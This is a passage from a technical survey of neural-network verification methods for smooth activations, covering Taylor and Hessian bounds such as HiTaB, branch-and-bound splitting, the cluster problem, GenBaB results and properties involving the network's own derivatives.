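On another penalised six-layer network, the curvature certificate proved 47.2% of CIFAR-10 images robust at radius 36/255, and an attack failed on 48.5%. This left at most 1.3% of the images undecided, so the bound can be nearly tight on a network trained for it. Entesari and colleagues also used curvature to prove that some images can be misclassified, but this only showed that at most 49.7% of images were robust, a weaker limit than the attack gave.

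A low curvature constant makes bounds tighter, but less curvature in the activation does not always make a network more robust. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the largest |σ″| with an adjustable family of activations. Across several architectures, datasets and training methods, adversarially trained networks were most robust when this maximum was between 4 and 10. For tanh and GELU it is only about 0.8. Below the range, the networks were not expressive enough, and above it, training reached sharper minima of the loss, which generalised worse.

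These results are consistent with the benefits of a curvature penalty, because the largest |σ″| does not determine how much the network curves with respect to its input. For example, tanh(6z)/6 has the same largest slope as tanh, but its largest curvature is 4.62, six times that of tanh. An ordinary tanh network can exactly reproduce a network that uses this activation by multiplying each neuron's incoming weights and bias by 6 and dividing its outgoing weights by 6. The two networks therefore have the same true Hessian with respect to the input.

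## Adding the Hessian and bounding how fast it changes

A curvature constant κ has to cover the most sharply curved point in the region. On a small region, the Hessian at the centre already describes most of the curvature, and automatic differentiation can compute it exactly for a network of any depth. HiTaB (Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds) uses this central Hessian and bounds how far the Hessian moves from it across the region. Entesari and Fazlyab presented HiTaB at the Learning for Dynamics and Control conference in June 2026.

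They motivate it with the claim that existing methods for smooth networks "exploit at most second-order information", which is too broad because Taylor-model tools already use higher-degree polynomials for each neuron. AutoBound, general-purpose software from *Automatically Bounding the Taylor Remainder Series* (2022), also goes further. It takes a function built from elementary operations and encloses it in a Taylor polynomial of any chosen degree whose last coefficient is an interval. The definition covers functions of one variable, so AutoBound in this form is not a verifier for networks with many inputs.

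Entesari and Fazlyab also claim, more narrowly, that HiTaB is the first practical reachability framework for smooth networks to use a Lipschitz constant of the Hessian systematically. None of the earlier tools described here is a counterexample. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* also uses its third-derivative bounds in branch and bound, but those bounds apply only to networks whose layers have Lipschitz constants of at most 1.

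### The cubic remainder

Let H be the Hessian at the centre x₀, and let τ be a Lipschitz constant of the Hessian, so that ‖∇²f(x) − ∇²f(y)‖ ≤ τ‖x − y‖. On the straight path from x₀ to x₀ + δ, a fraction t of the way along, the second derivative of f along the path differs from δᵀHδ by at most τt‖δ‖³. Integrating this error twice gives τ‖δ‖³/6, so

f(x₀ + δ) ≤ f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + τ‖δ‖³/6.

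The right-hand side is the pointwise model. It matches the value, gradient and Hessian of f at the centre, and its error bound falls to an eighth when the distance from the centre halves.

To bound f on a ball of radius ε, a tool has to maximise the model. Entesari and Fazlyab consider this intractable in general and maximise each term separately:

f(x) ≤ f(x₀) + ‖∇f(x₀)‖ε + ½λ₊ε² + τε³/6,

where λ₊ is the largest eigenvalue of H, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. This is the gradient Taylor bound with κ replaced by λ₊ + τε/3. It is therefore at least as tight as the gradient bound when

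ε ≤ 3(κ − λ₊)/τ.

HiTaB computes the Lipschitz, gradient and Hessian bounds and keeps the smallest. The first two add almost no computation, because the Hessian bound already requires the quantities they use.

For the example network h(x) = 2 tanh(1 + x) − tanh(1 + 2x), the gradient at the centre is zero and the second derivative is 1.28. The third derivative of tanh is at most 2 in absolute value, so the two neurons contribute at most 2 · 2 and 2³ · 2 to the third derivative of h, which gives τ = 20. The Hessian bound is then 0.771 at ε = 0.1 and 1.338 at ε = 0.5. The gradient bound, with the global curvature constant of 4.62, is 0.785 and 1.339. The two bounds are equal at ε = 3(4.62 − 1.28)/20, or about 0.50.

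### What maximising term by term costs

Take f(x) = gx + ½kx² with k negative and |g| at least |k|ε. Its second derivative is constant, so τ = 0 and the pointwise model equals f. The slope g + kx doesn't change sign for |x| ≤ ε, so the maximum is at an endpoint:

|g|ε − ½|k|ε².

The term-by-term bound is |g|ε, because λ₊ is zero. It exceeds the true maximum by ½|k|ε², a second-order error in ε, even though the model is exact.

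Positive curvature doesn't remove the problem when there are several inputs. If the gradient is nonzero, the maximum over a small ball lies close to x₀ + εu, where u is the unit vector along the gradient. The gap is then about

½(λ₊ − uᵀHu)ε².

The gap vanishes only if the gradient points in the direction of greatest upward curvature. The gradient bound has the same gap with κ in place of λ₊. So adding the Hessian usually improves the constant on ε² but leaves the convergence order at two.

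This loss does not appear in the example network, because its gradient at the centre is zero and its curvature there is positive, but it does appear for the single neuron tanh(1 + x). At ε = 0.1, the neuron's true maximum is 0.8005. Maximising the terms separately gives a bound of 0.8039, and maximising them jointly gives 0.8007. Halving ε shrinks the gap between the separate bound and the true maximum by a factor of about four, and the gap for the joint bound by about eight.

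On a ball, joint maximisation is also easier than the word "intractable" suggests. The cubic term is at most τε³/6, and once it has been split off, only a quadratic remains. With g = ∇f(x₀), the maximum of g·δ + ½δᵀHδ over the ball equals the infimum of

με² + ¼ gᵀ(μI − ½H)⁻¹g

over all μ ≥ 0 for which μI − ½H has only positive eigenvalues. Sharifi and Fazlyab already solve this problem by bisection on μ for networks with one hidden layer, using their matrix M instead of H. Adding τε³/6 to the result gives a bound whose gap is at most τε³/3, so it has order three at any depth.

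Entesari and Fazlyab report that tighter numerical procedures brought only modest gains for the extra computation. But their experiments used boxes, where joint maximisation is much harder than on balls. They leave the case of balls to future work.

### The extra factor for boxes

On a box of radius ε with n inputs, the gradient term is the same as in the gradient bound. To bound the quadratic term, HiTaB encloses the box in a ball of radius √n · ε, which gives

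½nλ₊ε² and τn^{3/2}ε³/6

for the last two terms. With six inputs, the factors are 6 and 14.7. The quadratic term is exact if the most strongly curved direction points at a corner of the box. If f curves along only one axis, it is n times too large.

The gradient bound on a box also has a factor of n in its curvature term, so on a cube the Hessian bound is still tighter for small enough ε. But the cubic term grows faster with n, so the radius at which the two bounds cross shrinks by a factor of √n.

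The Hessian bound does worse on long, thin boxes. Let D be the diagonal matrix of half-widths dᵢ. HiTaB's quadratic term is n/2 times the largest eigenvalue of DHD, while the gradient bound has ½κ Σdᵢ². Suppose one of six half-widths is 1, the others are 0.1, and f curves only along the long side, with second derivative k. HiTaB's term is then 3k and the gradient bound's is 0.525κ, so the Hessian helps only if k is below 17.5% of κ, even when τ is zero. Bounding the quadratic term by ½λ₊ Σdᵢ² is also valid and would avoid the loss here.

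### A recursion for the Hessian's Lipschitz constant

The main technical contribution of Entesari and Fazlyab is a way to compute τ for a deep network. It extends the composition rule for curvature constants by one derivative. Suppose that |σ′| ≤ p, |σ″| ≤ q and |σ‴| ≤ s, and that a neuron has incoming weights w. For the previous layer as a whole, let A be a Lipschitz constant of its outputs and B a Lipschitz constant of their Jacobian. For neuron i in that layer, let κᵢ be its curvature constant and τᵢ the Lipschitz constant of its Hessian. The new neuron then has

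τ = s‖w‖³A³ + 2q‖w‖²AB + Σᵢ |wᵢ|(q‖w‖Aκᵢ + pτᵢ).

The term with s accounts for how the neuron's own curvature changes with its pre-activation. The terms with q combine its curvature with that of the previous layer, and the term with p carries forward what the previous layer had accumulated. In the first hidden layer, only s‖w‖³ remains. LipLT gives A, and the method of Entesari and colleagues gives B and the κᵢ.

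The recursion multiplies norms, so it deteriorates with depth, and faster than the recursion for κ. Take a chain with one tanh neuron per layer and every weight equal to 2:

| Hidden layers | Curvature constant κ | Hessian's Lipschitz constant τ | Largest possible crossing radius, 3κ/τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.08 | 16 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 18.5 | 217 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 86.2 | 2,140 | 0.12 |

Each extra layer roughly halves the radius below which the Hessian bound can be tighter than the gradient bound.

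A smaller, anchored τ would be enough, because the remainder compares the Hessian at each point only with the Hessian at the centre. At z = 1, where both neurons of h operate, anchoring lowers the bound on the rate of change of tanh's second derivative from 2 to 0.922, which reduces τ for h from 20 to 9.2. Entesari and Fazlyab don't develop an anchored version of the recursion for deep networks.

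HiTaB also computes τ once, before it splits the input box, and re-evaluates only H for each part. A local τ can instead be computed by evaluating the third derivative over the region in interval arithmetic. *Universal Majorization-Minimization Algorithms* (2023) describes this classical method for derivatives of any order, warns that the result can be very loose, and introduces AutoBound for that reason. On h, where the formula is short, the method works well at ε = 0.1, giving τ = 4.28. At ε = 0.5, it gives 17.3, which is hardly better than the global value.

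### All the bounds on the example network

The table collects the upper bounds on h. "Local" constants come from each neuron's own pre-activation interval and take signs into account.

| Method | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.9370 | 1.8103 |
| Straight lines, midpoint tangent | 0.7752 | 1.1032 |
| Straight lines, tuned | 0.7744 | 1.0470 |
| Taylor models per neuron, degree 2 | 0.7691 | 1.2826 |
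| Taylor models per neuron, degree 3 | 0.7686 | 1.0452 |
| Lipschitz, global (LipSDP) | 0.9616 | 1.7616 |
| Lipschitz, local | 0.8016 | 1.5809 |
| Gradient, global | 0.7847 | 1.3389 |
| Gradient, local | 0.7707 | 1.0647 |
| Hessian, global | 0.7713 | 1.3382 |
| Hessian, global, anchored at the centre | 0.7695 | 1.1135 |
| Hessian, local | 0.7687 | 1.2826 |
| True maximum | 0.7686 | 0.9242 |

Among the three bounds with ordinary global constants, the Hessian bound is the tightest up to a radius of about 0.50, the gradient bound from there to 0.87, and the Lipschitz bound beyond that. Tuned straight lines become tighter than the global Hessian bound at a much smaller radius, about 0.19, because they adapt to each neuron's interval.

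At ε = 0.1, making the gradient bound local reduces the gap from 0.0161 to 0.0021, slightly more than adding the Hessian with a global constant, which reduces it to 0.0028. However, the signed local gradient bound exists only for networks with one hidden layer. HiTaB gets the signs of the curvature right at the centre of the input region for networks of any depth, which is probably its most useful property.

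Using local constants in both bounds also lowers the ε at which the gradient bound becomes tighter than the Hessian bound, from 0.50 to about 0.30. On a wide region, the second neuron's pre-activation reaches zero, where the third derivative of tanh is largest, and the Hessian bound applies the resulting τ everywhere in the region. At ε = 0.5, the Hessian bound is 1.233 even with the exact local τ, while the gradient bound with the exact local curvature is 0.965. Anchoring helps more here, and a local, anchored τ lowers the Hessian bound to 1.058, still slightly above the tuned lines.

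### The quadrotor experiment

Entesari and Fazlyab tested HiTaB on Sharifi and Fazlyab's six-variable quadrotor, with a tanh controller of the same size (two hidden layers of 32 neurons). They followed the reachable set through ten time steps, or one second of flight, and split the input boxes with the loop from ReachLipBnB. Both methods took their Lipschitz constants from LipLT. The branch counts and times are averages over ten runs, and the last column is the ratio of the two.

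| Tolerance | Bound | Branches | Time | Time per branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Gradient | 908,000 | 320 s | 0.35 ms |
| 0.01 | HiTaB | 119,700 | 109 s | 0.91 ms |
| 0.001 | Gradient | 1,613,000 | 555 s | 0.34 ms |
| 0.001 | HiTaB | 434,800 | 531 s | 1.22 ms |

At the looser tolerance, HiTaB needed between an eighth and a seventh as many branches and about a third as much time. At the tighter one, it needed just over a quarter as many branches but was only 24 seconds faster. The standard deviations of the two runtimes were 45 and 37 seconds, so this difference may be noise.

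Each branch takes longer because HiTaB computes a Hessian and its largest eigenvalue. With six inputs, the matrix is small, and forming it explicitly was faster than the alternatives. For larger inputs, Entesari and Fazlyab suggest estimating the eigenvalue with power iteration or the Lanczos method. Both methods approach the largest eigenvalue from below, so stopping early could make the bound unsound unless the tool adds a margin for the error. HiTaB currently runs only on a CPU, and moving it to a GPU might reduce the time per branch.

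Tightening the tolerance multiplied HiTaB's branches by 3.6 and the baseline's by only 1.8. This is surprising because Entesari and Fazlyab expect second-order information to help most on small boxes, and a tighter tolerance requires smaller boxes. Maximising the terms separately usually leaves both bounds at order two, which could explain why HiTaB's advantage doesn't grow, but not why it shrinks.

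The experiment compares HiTaB only with the gradient bound of Sharifi and Fazlyab, which comes from the same group at Johns Hopkins University. It tests one network and includes no linear relaxation or Taylor-model tool, so it shows what the Hessian adds to the group's own method but not how HiTaB compares with the rest of the field.

Even within that method, improving the constants may help as much as adding another derivative. With LipSDP constants, Sharifi and Fazlyab's gradient bound was slower than HiTaB at tolerance 0.01 (181 seconds) but faster at 0.001 (455 seconds), although the two papers may have used different machines. Entesari and Fazlyab did not report results for HiTaB with LipSDP constants.

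## Splitting the domain, and what a loose bound costs

HiTaB and the gradient method both reach their tolerance by branch and bound, which keeps splitting regions until the bounds are tight enough. A looser bound requires more regions. The number of extra regions depends on how fast the gap between the bound and the true value shrinks as the regions get smaller, and on what the tool splits.

### Cutting an input or cutting a neuron

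The simplest cut halves the range of one input. For the example network h(x) = 2 tanh(1 + x) − tanh(1 + 2x) with |x| ≤ 0.5, a cut at x = 0 leaves two boxes of radius 0.25. The new upper bound is the larger of the two boxes' bounds:

| Method | Bound before | Bound after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1.8103 | 1.5232 | 0.886 | 0.599 |
| Lipschitz, global (LipSDP) | 1.7616 | 1.3082 | 0.837 | 0.384 |
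| Gradient, global | 1.3389 | 1.0475 | 0.415 | 0.123 |
| Hessian, global | 1.3382 | 0.9987 | 0.414 | 0.075 |
| Straight lines, tuned | 1.0470 | 0.9253 | 0.123 | 0.001 |

Splitting improves the bound from tuned lines the most, partly by luck. The maximum is at x = −0.5, where the chord for the second neuron is exact. After the split, the best tangent for the first neuron touches the curve very close to that point.

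A tool can also split a neuron's pre-activation interval [l, u] at a point p inside it, then solve one problem with z ≤ p and another with z ≥ p. For a neuron in the first layer, this splits the input region along the flat surface where the weighted sum of the inputs equals p. For a later neuron, the surface is curved. Because h has only one input, splitting its second neuron at p = 1 is the same as splitting the input at x = 0.

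Neuron splitting suits ReLU networks because, after a cut at zero, a neuron is the identity on one side and constant on the other, so its relaxation error disappears. If N neurons have intervals that contain zero, splitting them all gives at most 2ᴺ parts. Every neuron is linear on each part, so a linear program can check each part exactly.

A smooth neuron is still curved on both sides of the cut. On [0, 2], the maximum gap between tanh and its chord is 0.283. Cutting at 1 leaves gaps of 0.082 on [0, 1] and 0.043 on [1, 2], while cutting at 0.87 leaves about 0.06 on both sides. The choice of cut point p therefore matters, whereas for ReLU zero is the only sensible choice. Each further halving of the interval divides the upper bound on the gap by four, but no finite number of cuts brings the gap to zero.

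### Boxes that pile up around a maximum

Suppose f has a smooth maximum f* at a point x* in the interior of the input region. The gradient is zero there, so if the smallest downward curvature at x* is λ > 0, then f is at most about f* − ½λr² at a small distance r from x*.

Now cut the neighbourhood into boxes of radius ε, and suppose the method's gap on each box is Cεᵖ, where p is its convergence order. Even if the search already knows f*, it can discard a box only if the box's upper bound is no higher than f*. For a box at distance r that is large compared with ε, the upper bound is about f* − ½λr² + Cεᵖ, so the box survives if

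r < √(2C/λ) · ε^{p/2}.

The survivors fill a ball of this radius in n dimensions. Its volume is proportional to ε^{pn/2}, and each box has volume (2ε)ⁿ, so the number of surviving boxes is proportional to

ε^{(p−2)n/2}.

With order one, the number of remaining boxes grows as ε^{−n/2} as the boxes shrink. With order two, the powers of ε cancel and the number stays constant, but the constant contains the factor (C/λ)^{n/2}, which can be exponential in n. With order three, the surviving region shrinks faster than the boxes do, and eventually only boxes that touch x* remain.

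Du and Kearfott described this behaviour in 1994 and named it the cluster problem. According to *The cluster problem revisited* (Wechsung, Schaber and Barton, 2013), Du and Kearfott, and later Neumaier, concluded that in the worst case a method needs an order of at least two to overcome it.

The six-input function f(x) = f* − ½‖x − x*‖² shows the size of the effect when x* is at the centre of one of the boxes. Within distance 1 of x*, its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its exact curvature constant κ is also 1, and the last column shows the result when a tool overestimates κ tenfold.

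| Radius ε | Lipschitz bound, L = 1 | Gradient bound, κ = 1 | Gradient bound, κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,237 boxes | 729 boxes | 83,197 boxes |
| 0.01 | About 9.5 million | 729 | 83,197 |
| 0.001 | About 9.5 billion | 729 | 83,197 |

At ε = 0.1, the Lipschitz bound leaves fewer boxes than the gradient bound with the poor constant. Each tenfold reduction in ε from there multiplies the number of boxes the Lipschitz bound leaves by about 1,000. The gradient bound with the exact constant leaves 3⁶ = 729 boxes, the box containing the maximum and all its neighbours.

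Wechsung and colleagues worked out how the count depends on the constant when the order is two. They write the gap as at most Kw², where w = 2ε is the full width of the box, and bound the number of boxes needed to cover the region that survives:

| Constant K | Boxes, n inputs | n = 6 | n = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to λ/8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| λ/8 to λ/4 | 1 + 2n | 13 | 6,145 |
| λ/4 to 3λ/8 | 1 + 2n² | 73 | About 19 million |
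| Above 9λ/4 | Exponential in n | | |

Two methods of order two can therefore behave very differently. The result assumes that the maximum is at the centre of a box. If the maximum is on a corner shared by several boxes, up to 2ⁿ boxes contain it and no bound can discard them. Repeated halving can easily cause this, because the centre of the original region becomes a corner once every side has been cut.

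The gradient Taylor bound can't meet the best of these conditions in more than one dimension. On a box centred at the maximum, its gap is ½κnε², or κnw²/8, so K is at least κn/8. Since κ is never smaller than λ, K exceeds λ/8 when n is at least two. To avoid the exponential case, κ must be at most 18λ/n. That limit is 3λ for six inputs, which a good estimate might achieve, but 0.023λ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, which is impossible.

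### Which methods suffer

The table below compares the methods by the convergence orders derived in earlier sections. Its last column shows how the number of surviving boxes grows around a smooth interior maximum.

| Method | Order | Boxes as ε shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 | Grow as ε^{−n/2} |
| Lipschitz bound, fixed constant | 1 | Grow as ε^{−n/2} |
| Lipschitz bound, exact local constant | 2 | Constant |
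| Linear relaxation of a smooth network | At least 2 | Constant or fewer |
| Gradient Taylor bound, fixed κ | 2 | Constant |
| Hessian Taylor bound, terms maximised separately | Usually 2 | Constant |
| Hessian Taylor bound on a ball, maximised jointly | 3 | Only those at the maximum |

The result for linear relaxation has counterparts for general functions. Kannan and Barton (2017), in *The cluster problem in constrained global optimization*, report that Bompadre and Mitsos proved in 2012 how convergence order carries through compositions of convex relaxations, and showed that several standard relaxations converge with order two.

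Linear relaxation has order two, which weakens Sharifi and Fazlyab's objection that CROWN's lines match neither the value nor the gradient of the network at the centre. The objection holds at a fixed radius, but as the box shrinks, the slopes of a neuron's two lines both approach the activation's slope at the centre. Back-substitution multiplies these slopes by the weights, as the chain rule does, so the coefficients of the final linear bound approach the network's gradient. On h, where the gradient at the centre is zero, the coefficient with midpoint tangents is −0.124 at ε = 0.5 and −0.008 at ε = 0.1. The error in the coefficients is at most proportional to ε, so over a distance of ε it adds an error of at most order ε² to the bound. A tool that never computes a gradient therefore has the same convergence order as one that does, and their bounds can differ only in the constants.

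For a ReLU neuron whose kink stays inside its interval, linear relaxation has only order one, because the gap shrinks in proportion to the width. But a maximum formed by kinks is less vulnerable to clustering, because the function falls off linearly around it. If f drops by at least gr at distance r, a box remains only while gr is below about Cε, so the number of remaining boxes is constant even with order one. Kannan and Barton cite an earlier proof by Wechsung that order one may be enough at such a point.

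They prove a similar result for a maximum on the boundary of the allowed region, provided f falls linearly in every direction that stays inside. A corner of a box of inputs meets this condition if f decreases linearly along every edge leading away from it, as h does from its maximum at x = −0.5. If the maximum is on a face, f can be flat to first order in k of the coordinates, and an order-one method leaves about ε^{−k/2} boxes.

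The available experiments do not isolate this effect. In Entesari and Fazlyab's quadrotor test, a tenfold tighter tolerance multiplied the number of branches by 1.8 for the gradient bound and 3.6 for HiTaB. A bound of order one would predict a factor of about 1,000 for an interior maximum in six dimensions. Order two predicts small factors, but maxima at corners would also keep them small. Over a short time step, the quadrotor's next state is its current state plus a small change, so in many directions the maximum probably lies at a corner.

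Checking a safety limit is also easier than finding a maximum. If the true maximum is below the limit by a margin m, the search can discard any box whose gap is smaller than m. The margin replaces the tolerance, so clustering becomes severe only when m is small.

### GenBaB: splitting smooth neurons

Shi and colleagues built GenBaB to extend neuron splitting from ReLU to general nonlinear functions, including multiplication and division. GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, which combines the tuned linear bounds of α-CROWN with branch and bound. It first runs linear relaxation on the whole problem and splits only if that fails to prove the property. Each part of the search is defined by a list of pre-activation intervals. GenBaB takes a part, chooses a neuron and a split point, and computes bounds for the two resulting parts, using Lagrange multipliers to enforce the restriction on the split neuron.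 It discards any part for which the bounds prove the property, and repeats until none remain or time runs out.

GenBaB chooses the split point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides of the cut. Computing this during the search would be slow, so GenBaB builds a lookup table beforehand. For an activation with one input, the table covers intervals between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01. During verification, GenBaB looks up the nearest interval and uses its stored split point, or the interval's midpoint if the table has no valid one. Building the table takes 49 to 112 seconds for sigmoid, tanh, sine and GELU, and GenBaB can reuse it for every input to the same network.

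For tanh on [0, 2], this rule puts the split near 0.9, which reduces the total area between the lines from 0.559 to 0.118. Splitting in the middle reduces it to 0.124, so the table can improve on that only slightly here.

The choice of neuron matters more, but computing a full new bound for every candidate would take too long. BaBSR, an earlier heuristic for ReLU networks, passes the linear bound back only as far as the candidate neuron and ignores the remaining linear terms. GenBaB keeps these terms by using two linear functions of the network's input that enclose each pre-activation, which it stores during the first run. To score a candidate, it substitutes these functions into the remaining terms, which gives a bound in terms of the input without going back through the earlier layers. It uses the result to estimate how much a split would tighten the final bound.

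Shi and colleagues measured how much each part contributed on CIFAR-10 networks, with every pixel allowed to change by up to 1/255 and a time limit of 300 seconds. They first removed the images that plain CROWN could verify and those where an attack found a counterexample, then kept up to 100 of the rest. The table gives the number verified for networks with four layers of 100 neurons. "Basic splitting" uses an extended version of BaBSR and always cuts in the middle.

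| Activation | Tuned lines, no splitting | Basic splitting | With GenBaB's choice of neuron | With stored split points too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GELU | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |

The rise from 4% to 60% on the sine network is the largest, and nearly all of it comes from choosing the right neurons to split. Sine bends repeatedly, so linear bounds over a wide interval are very loose and a few splits help a lot. The stored split points add only one image for sigmoid and tanh but eight for GELU, whose curvature is concentrated near zero. The percentages cover only images that were too hard for plain CROWN, so they understate the share of all images that these tools can verify.

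The benefit shrinks on larger networks. With 500 neurons per layer, GenBaB raised the number of verified images from 16 to 24 for sigmoid, from 4 to 22 for sine and from 27 to 39 for GELU. Basic splitting also verified 39 images on the GELU network. On a tanh network with six layers of 100 neurons, the number rose from 6 to 10.

On some networks splitting made almost no difference. These are results for the first 100 test images of MNIST, with the last column giving the most that any sound tool could verify:

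| MNIST network | No splitting | GenBaB | Upper limit from attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 6 × 100 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| Sigmoid, 9 × 100 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| Tanh, 6 × 100 | 65 | 65 | 94 |
| Tanh, 9 × 100 | 58 | 59 | 96 |

Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds on the unsolved images are too loose for splitting to fix, possibly because these networks weren't trained for robustness. The design of the search may also contribute. To save time, GenBaB updates only the interval of the neuron it splits, so splitting a neuron in an early layer doesn't narrow the intervals of later layers, where most of the looseness builds up in a deep network.

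With larger perturbations, the benefit of splitting depended on the activation function. Shi and colleagues also allowed changes of 8/255 on the CIFAR-10 networks with four layers of 100 neurons. Splitting increased the number of images GenBaB verified from 34 to 35 with GELU, and from 2 to 22 with sine.

They also tested vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and contain multiplication, division, exponentials and square roots as well as ReLU. Splitting raised the number of images verified from 1 to 49 on one of these networks and from 3 to 72 on another, but splitting only the ReLU neurons already gave 47 and 70. Splitting the smooth operations as well added just two images in each case, so these large gains are little evidence of the value of splitting smooth functions.

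In a power-grid problem, the network predicts an operating plan for power plants, and the property limits how badly the plan can violate physical constraints that involve sines, products and squares. Of 22 instances without a known counterexample, the tool verified 16 without splitting, 21 when it split only ReLU neurons, and all 22 with GenBaB, which can also split the other nonlinearities.

Such comparisons need to be checked for soundness. Shi and colleagues point out that an earlier study reported 96 verified images for the nine-layer sigmoid network, but their own attack showed that at most 92 can be robust.

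### Smooth networks in the verification competition

VNN-COMP runs tools on the same problems with hardware of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes 25 benchmarks and seven ranked tools. α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third.

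This ranking is a poor guide to smooth networks, because most of the benchmarks use ReLU. Their overview lists sigmoid, trigonometric functions or softmax for only five benchmarks, and tanh or GELU for none. Four of the five are:

| Benchmark | Smooth parts | Varying inputs | Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| NN4Sys (database and video-streaming systems) | Sigmoid | 1–308 | Regular |
| Dist Shift (changes in the data distribution) | Sigmoid | 792 | Regular |
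| ML4ACOPF (the power-grid problem) | Sigmoid, sine, cosine, squares | 22–402 | Extended |
| ViT (vision transformers) | Softmax | 3,072 | Extended |

The fifth, Yolo, combines ReLU with sigmoid and was also in the extended track. A benchmark went into that track if fewer than half of the participants voted to include it in the regular one. According to the teams' descriptions, only α,β-CROWN and PyRAT entered the ViT and Yolo benchmarks.

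The α,β-CROWN team proposed the ViT benchmark and filtered it much as in the GenBaB experiments, removing images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify and images with known counterexamples. In Kaulen and colleagues' report, the team warns that such a benchmark may not expose unsound tools, since "verified" is nearly always the right answer.

### Few inputs or many

One advantage of input splitting over neuron splitting is that a smaller input box narrows the intervals of all the neurons that depend on the cut input, in every layer, as long as the tool recomputes them. This works well with few inputs, but for a first-layer neuron with equal weights on six inputs, halving the range of one input narrows the neuron's interval by only 8%, and halving all six ranges produces 64 boxes.

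With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, halving one range narrows the interval by 0.016%, and halving all of them would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. The networks with four layers of 100 neurons have at most 400 neurons to split, and splitting one neuron constrains a combination of all the pixels. Neuron splitting is also exponential in the worst case, but with a good heuristic, splitting only a few neurons may be enough.

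Splitting the inputs is usually feasible for controllers, and ReachLipBnB, the gradient method and HiTaB all split only the inputs. Among the competition tools, PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLU neurons on larger networks, CORA splits both at the same time, and α,β-CROWN supports either. In 2025, α,β-CROWN added a procedure that removes parts of the domain already shown to be irrelevant. Its team says this can more than halve the time needed to verify a controller's stability.

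Image problems can become small enough for input splitting if the images are first described with fewer variables. One VNN-COMP benchmark puts a generative network in front of the network that processes the image. The generator turns a distance and four noise variables into a picture of a vehicle ahead, so the combined network has only five inputs. The guarantee covers only the pictures the generator can produce.

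## Properties that involve the network's own derivatives

The methods above bound a network's output. In some applications, the property to prove also contains the network's gradient or Hessian, so a tool has to bound these derivatives for their own sake.

Control barrier functions are one example. Suppose a system's state x changes at the rate F(x, u), where u is the control input, and a function B marks the safe states as those with B(x) ≤ 0. The system can stay safe if, at every state on the boundary B(x) = 0, some allowed u satisfies

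∇B(x)·F(x, u) ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is the rate at which B changes along the system's motion. A neural network can serve as B and describe irregular safe sets, but someone then has to prove the inequality.

A Lyapunov function V proves stability in a similar way. It is zero at the equilibrium, and everywhere else V(x) must be positive and ∇V(x)·F(x) must be negative. V then falls along every trajectory, like the energy of a pendulum with friction.

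Physics-informed networks involve second derivatives as well. Such a network v(t, x) approximates the solution of a differential equation. For Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the residual is

r = vₜ + v·vₓ − (0.01/π)vₓₓ,

where the subscripts denote partial derivatives. An exact solution has r = 0 everywhere, so the task is to prove that |r| stays small.

Every derivative in the property raises the order of the derivatives that a Taylor bound needs. Let L, κ and τ be Lipschitz constants of V, its gradient and its Hessian. Let M be the largest value of ‖F‖, and let L_F and κ_F be Lipschitz constants of F and its Jacobian. Differentiating ∇V·F twice gives the curvature constant

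τM + 2κL_F + Lκ_F.

A gradient Taylor bound on the Lyapunov condition therefore needs τ, which HiTaB uses only in its cubic remainder. The same kind of bound on the Burgers residual would need fourth derivatives of v. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* applies Taylor expansions to the Lyapunov condition itself.

ReLU networks avoid this difficulty because their gradient is constant on each linear piece. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) enumerate the pieces of a ReLU Lyapunov function and test the condition exactly on each one, while keeping the system's smooth dynamics. They also prove that the verification problem is co-NP-complete, so it can still be intractable when there are many pieces.

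### Enclosing the slope of one neuron

By the chain rule, the gradient contains the slope σ′ of every neuron. For tanh, σ′(z) = 1 − tanh² z is bell-shaped and peaks at zero. The table compares straight-line enclosures on two intervals.

| | z in [−1, 1] | z in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Range of σ′ | 0.420 to 1 | 0.420 to 1 |
| Upper line for σ′ | 1 | 1.153 − 0.733z |
| Lower line for σ′ | 0.420 | 1 − 0.580z |
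| Average distance between these lines | 0.580 | 0.077 |
| Average distance between CROWN's lines for tanh | 0.109 | 0.081 |

On [−1, 1], σ′ rises and then falls by the same amount. The upper and lower bounding lines with the smallest area between them are flat, so they are no tighter than the range of σ′. Tanh only rises on this interval, and its bounding lines are about a fifth as far apart. On [0, 1], σ′ only falls, and lines bound it about as tightly as they bound tanh.

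The difference is larger on short intervals around zero, where tanh is almost straight but σ′ bends most. On [−0.1, 0.1], the lines for tanh are 0.00017 apart and those for σ′ are 0.0099 apart. The largest curvature also grows with each derivative, from 0.770 for tanh to 2 for σ′ and 4.09 for σ″.

A tool with no special rule for σ′ can build σ′ from tanh and a square and relax each operation. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) instead derives bounding lines directly for the bell-shaped derivatives of tanh and sigmoid, to verify neural Lyapunov functions. On [0, 1], relaxing tanh and the square separately, with midpoint tangents, leaves lines 0.207 apart on average, which is 2.7 times the distance between the direct lines in the table.

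### Multiplying slopes across layers

In a network with several hidden layers, the gradient is a product:

∇f = WₘSₘ₋₁Wₘ₋₁ ⋯ S₁W₁,

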